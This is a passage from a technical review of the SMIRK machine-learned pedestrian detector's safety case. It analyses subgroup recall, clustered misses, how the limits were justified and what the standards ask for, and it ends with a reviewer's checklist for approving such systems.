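| Group | Recall, network alone | Recall with anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Running | 98.7% | 96.7% |
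| Walking | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Touching the edge of the image | 84.0% | 78.1% |
| Men | 99.9% | 96.2% |
| Women | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Children | 93.9% | 93.6% |

Pedestrians at the edge of the image have by far the lowest recall. The network alone missed 165 of them, the same number it missed within 50 metres overall, so these are probably the same cases. The network misses 16% of people in this position, who may be just stepping into view, and the average miss rate of 0.18% does not show this.

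SMIRK detected 99.4% of children within 80 metres. Most of its misses occurred beyond that distance, outside the required range, so the overall figures for children understate how well the system performs where detection is required.

The groups "men", "women" and "children" each consist of one simulated figure. The man, a construction worker, accounts for 2,546 of the 2,762 detections that the anomaly detector wrongly rejected, presumably because his work clothes don't resemble anything in the training data. Borg and colleagues deliberately used different figures in the training, development-test and verification data, which is good practice, but results for three figures can't show how well the system detects men, women and children in general.

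The results also show that misses cluster strongly. The network alone missed 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres. If the misses had been independent, about one run in 50,000 would have contained two or more. In fact, one in 760 did, about 70 times as many. A safety case that put SMIRK's recall into a binomial formula would therefore be far too optimistic.

Tests of the whole system were more encouraging. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and did so again in all 25 when the testers varied the numerical settings by up to 10%. But 50 successes only support an upper limit of 5.8% on the miss probability, and only if the scenarios are independent and representative. The testers chose them to cover combinations of conditions, not to form an independent, representative sample.

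Two of the 25 scenarios ended in a collision because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. In one, the car slowed from 11 to 3 metres per second. In the other, it started at 16 metres per second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99, although the log shows no delay before braking. A reviewer would want to know why it didn't slow to about 12, as it should have with braking similar to that in the first collision.

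### Do SMIRK's limits follow from a hazard rate?

Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and based the limits for misses and false positives on an earlier study. The limits for runs and position come from the crossing requirements. Their hazard analysis rates the severity of each hazard and how well the driver could control it, but they don't cite a tolerable frequency when explaining the limits.

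They write that they validated the 93% empirically, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. Such tests can show that a limit is achievable, but they can show that it is strict enough only if they also measure how often the system may fail.

The four-second time limit is better justified, because it was checked against braking distances at different speeds. Part of the justification for the run requirement does not hold for SMIRK, which has a lower frame rate. The crossing study assumes 30 images a second, so five images cover about a sixth of a second. SMIRK processes ten a second, so five images cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

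The limits are also inconsistent with each other. A network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 7% would have two or more misses in 4.2% of runs, which breaks the run requirement whether its limit is 1% or 3%. If the limits came from the same target, developers would probably have noticed this.

To judge the 7% miss rate, a reviewer would need an encounter rate, a tolerable accident rate and the probability that the driver also fails to brake. Suppose the driver fails to brake in one case out of 100, the car is allowed to hit a missed pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours, and a missed pedestrian stays missed for the whole encounter. Then 7% is acceptable only if the car meets pedestrians on a collision course less than once in 7,000 hours.

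The limit on false positives also needs an encounter rate. If the radar reports one harmless object an hour and the network processes 40 images of it over four seconds, a false-positive rate of 0.1% per image could cause up to 0.04 false brakings an hour, or one every 25 hours. The worked example in ISO 21448 allows one every 200,000 hours.

The published argument handles this gap by explicitly assuming that the safety requirements allocated to the component are correct. This is a legitimate way to limit the scope of a safety case for one component, but someone else must still prove the second of Burton's six points. SMIRK is a research demonstrator and has no manufacturer who would have to do so.

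### What standards ask for

Gauerhof and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the established functional-safety standard for road vehicles, doesn't consider machine-learned models. ISO 21448 comes closer to a traceable link between failure rates and detector metrics through its acceptance criteria and validation targets. But a target defined as a distance driven without a dangerous event has no connection to recall. Borg and colleagues add that each developer has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

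AMLAS calls more directly for a link between failure rates and detector metrics, but it is a method, not a regulation. These figures can at least be used in the failure model in ANSI/UL 4600.

New rules are meant to fill these gaps. In 2022, Borg and colleagues named the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the International Organization for Standardization among the bodies working on them, and mentioned a future standard, ISO 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A safety case should therefore name the edition of every standard it follows. For each limit, it should state whether the standard prescribes the number or the developer derived it, because a reference to a standard can easily be mistaken for a derivation.

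### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can find many serious errors without running the detector. It helps to trace the hazard rate through the document to the test result, writing down the unit at every step. Each sign in the table is a reason to withhold approval until the developer explains it, though the signs don't prove that a system is unsafe.

| What to check | Visible sign of failure | What to ask for |
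|---|---|---|
| The units match from hazard to metric | A rate per hour stands next to a recall per image, with no encounter rate between them | The full calculation, with units |
| The target is older than the test | The limit has no derivation, lies just beyond the measured result, or differs between the requirement and the test report | Dated versions of both documents |
| Data support every claim of independence | The argument multiplies miss rates or uses a binomial formula without counting joint or successive misses | Misses per encounter and joint misses per pair of channels |
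| The final test uses new data | The same sites, journeys or people appear in the tuning and test data, as one training figure does in four of SMIRK's 25 pedestrian scenarios | A list of sites, journeys and people for each dataset |
| The threshold stayed fixed after validation | The threshold in the released software differs from the one in the test report | A repeat of the test with the released settings |
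| The sample size counts encounters | The confidence bound uses the number of images | The number of independent encounters |
| Percentages have the right denominator | "Detection rate" changes when someone adds empty images | The raw counts |
| Averages don't hide a weak group | The report gives one overall recall, or a subgroup contains only a handful of people or places | Misses and encounters for each group |
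| Someone monitors the assumptions | An assumption has no owner and no limit at which operation must stop | A named person, a measured quantity and a limit |
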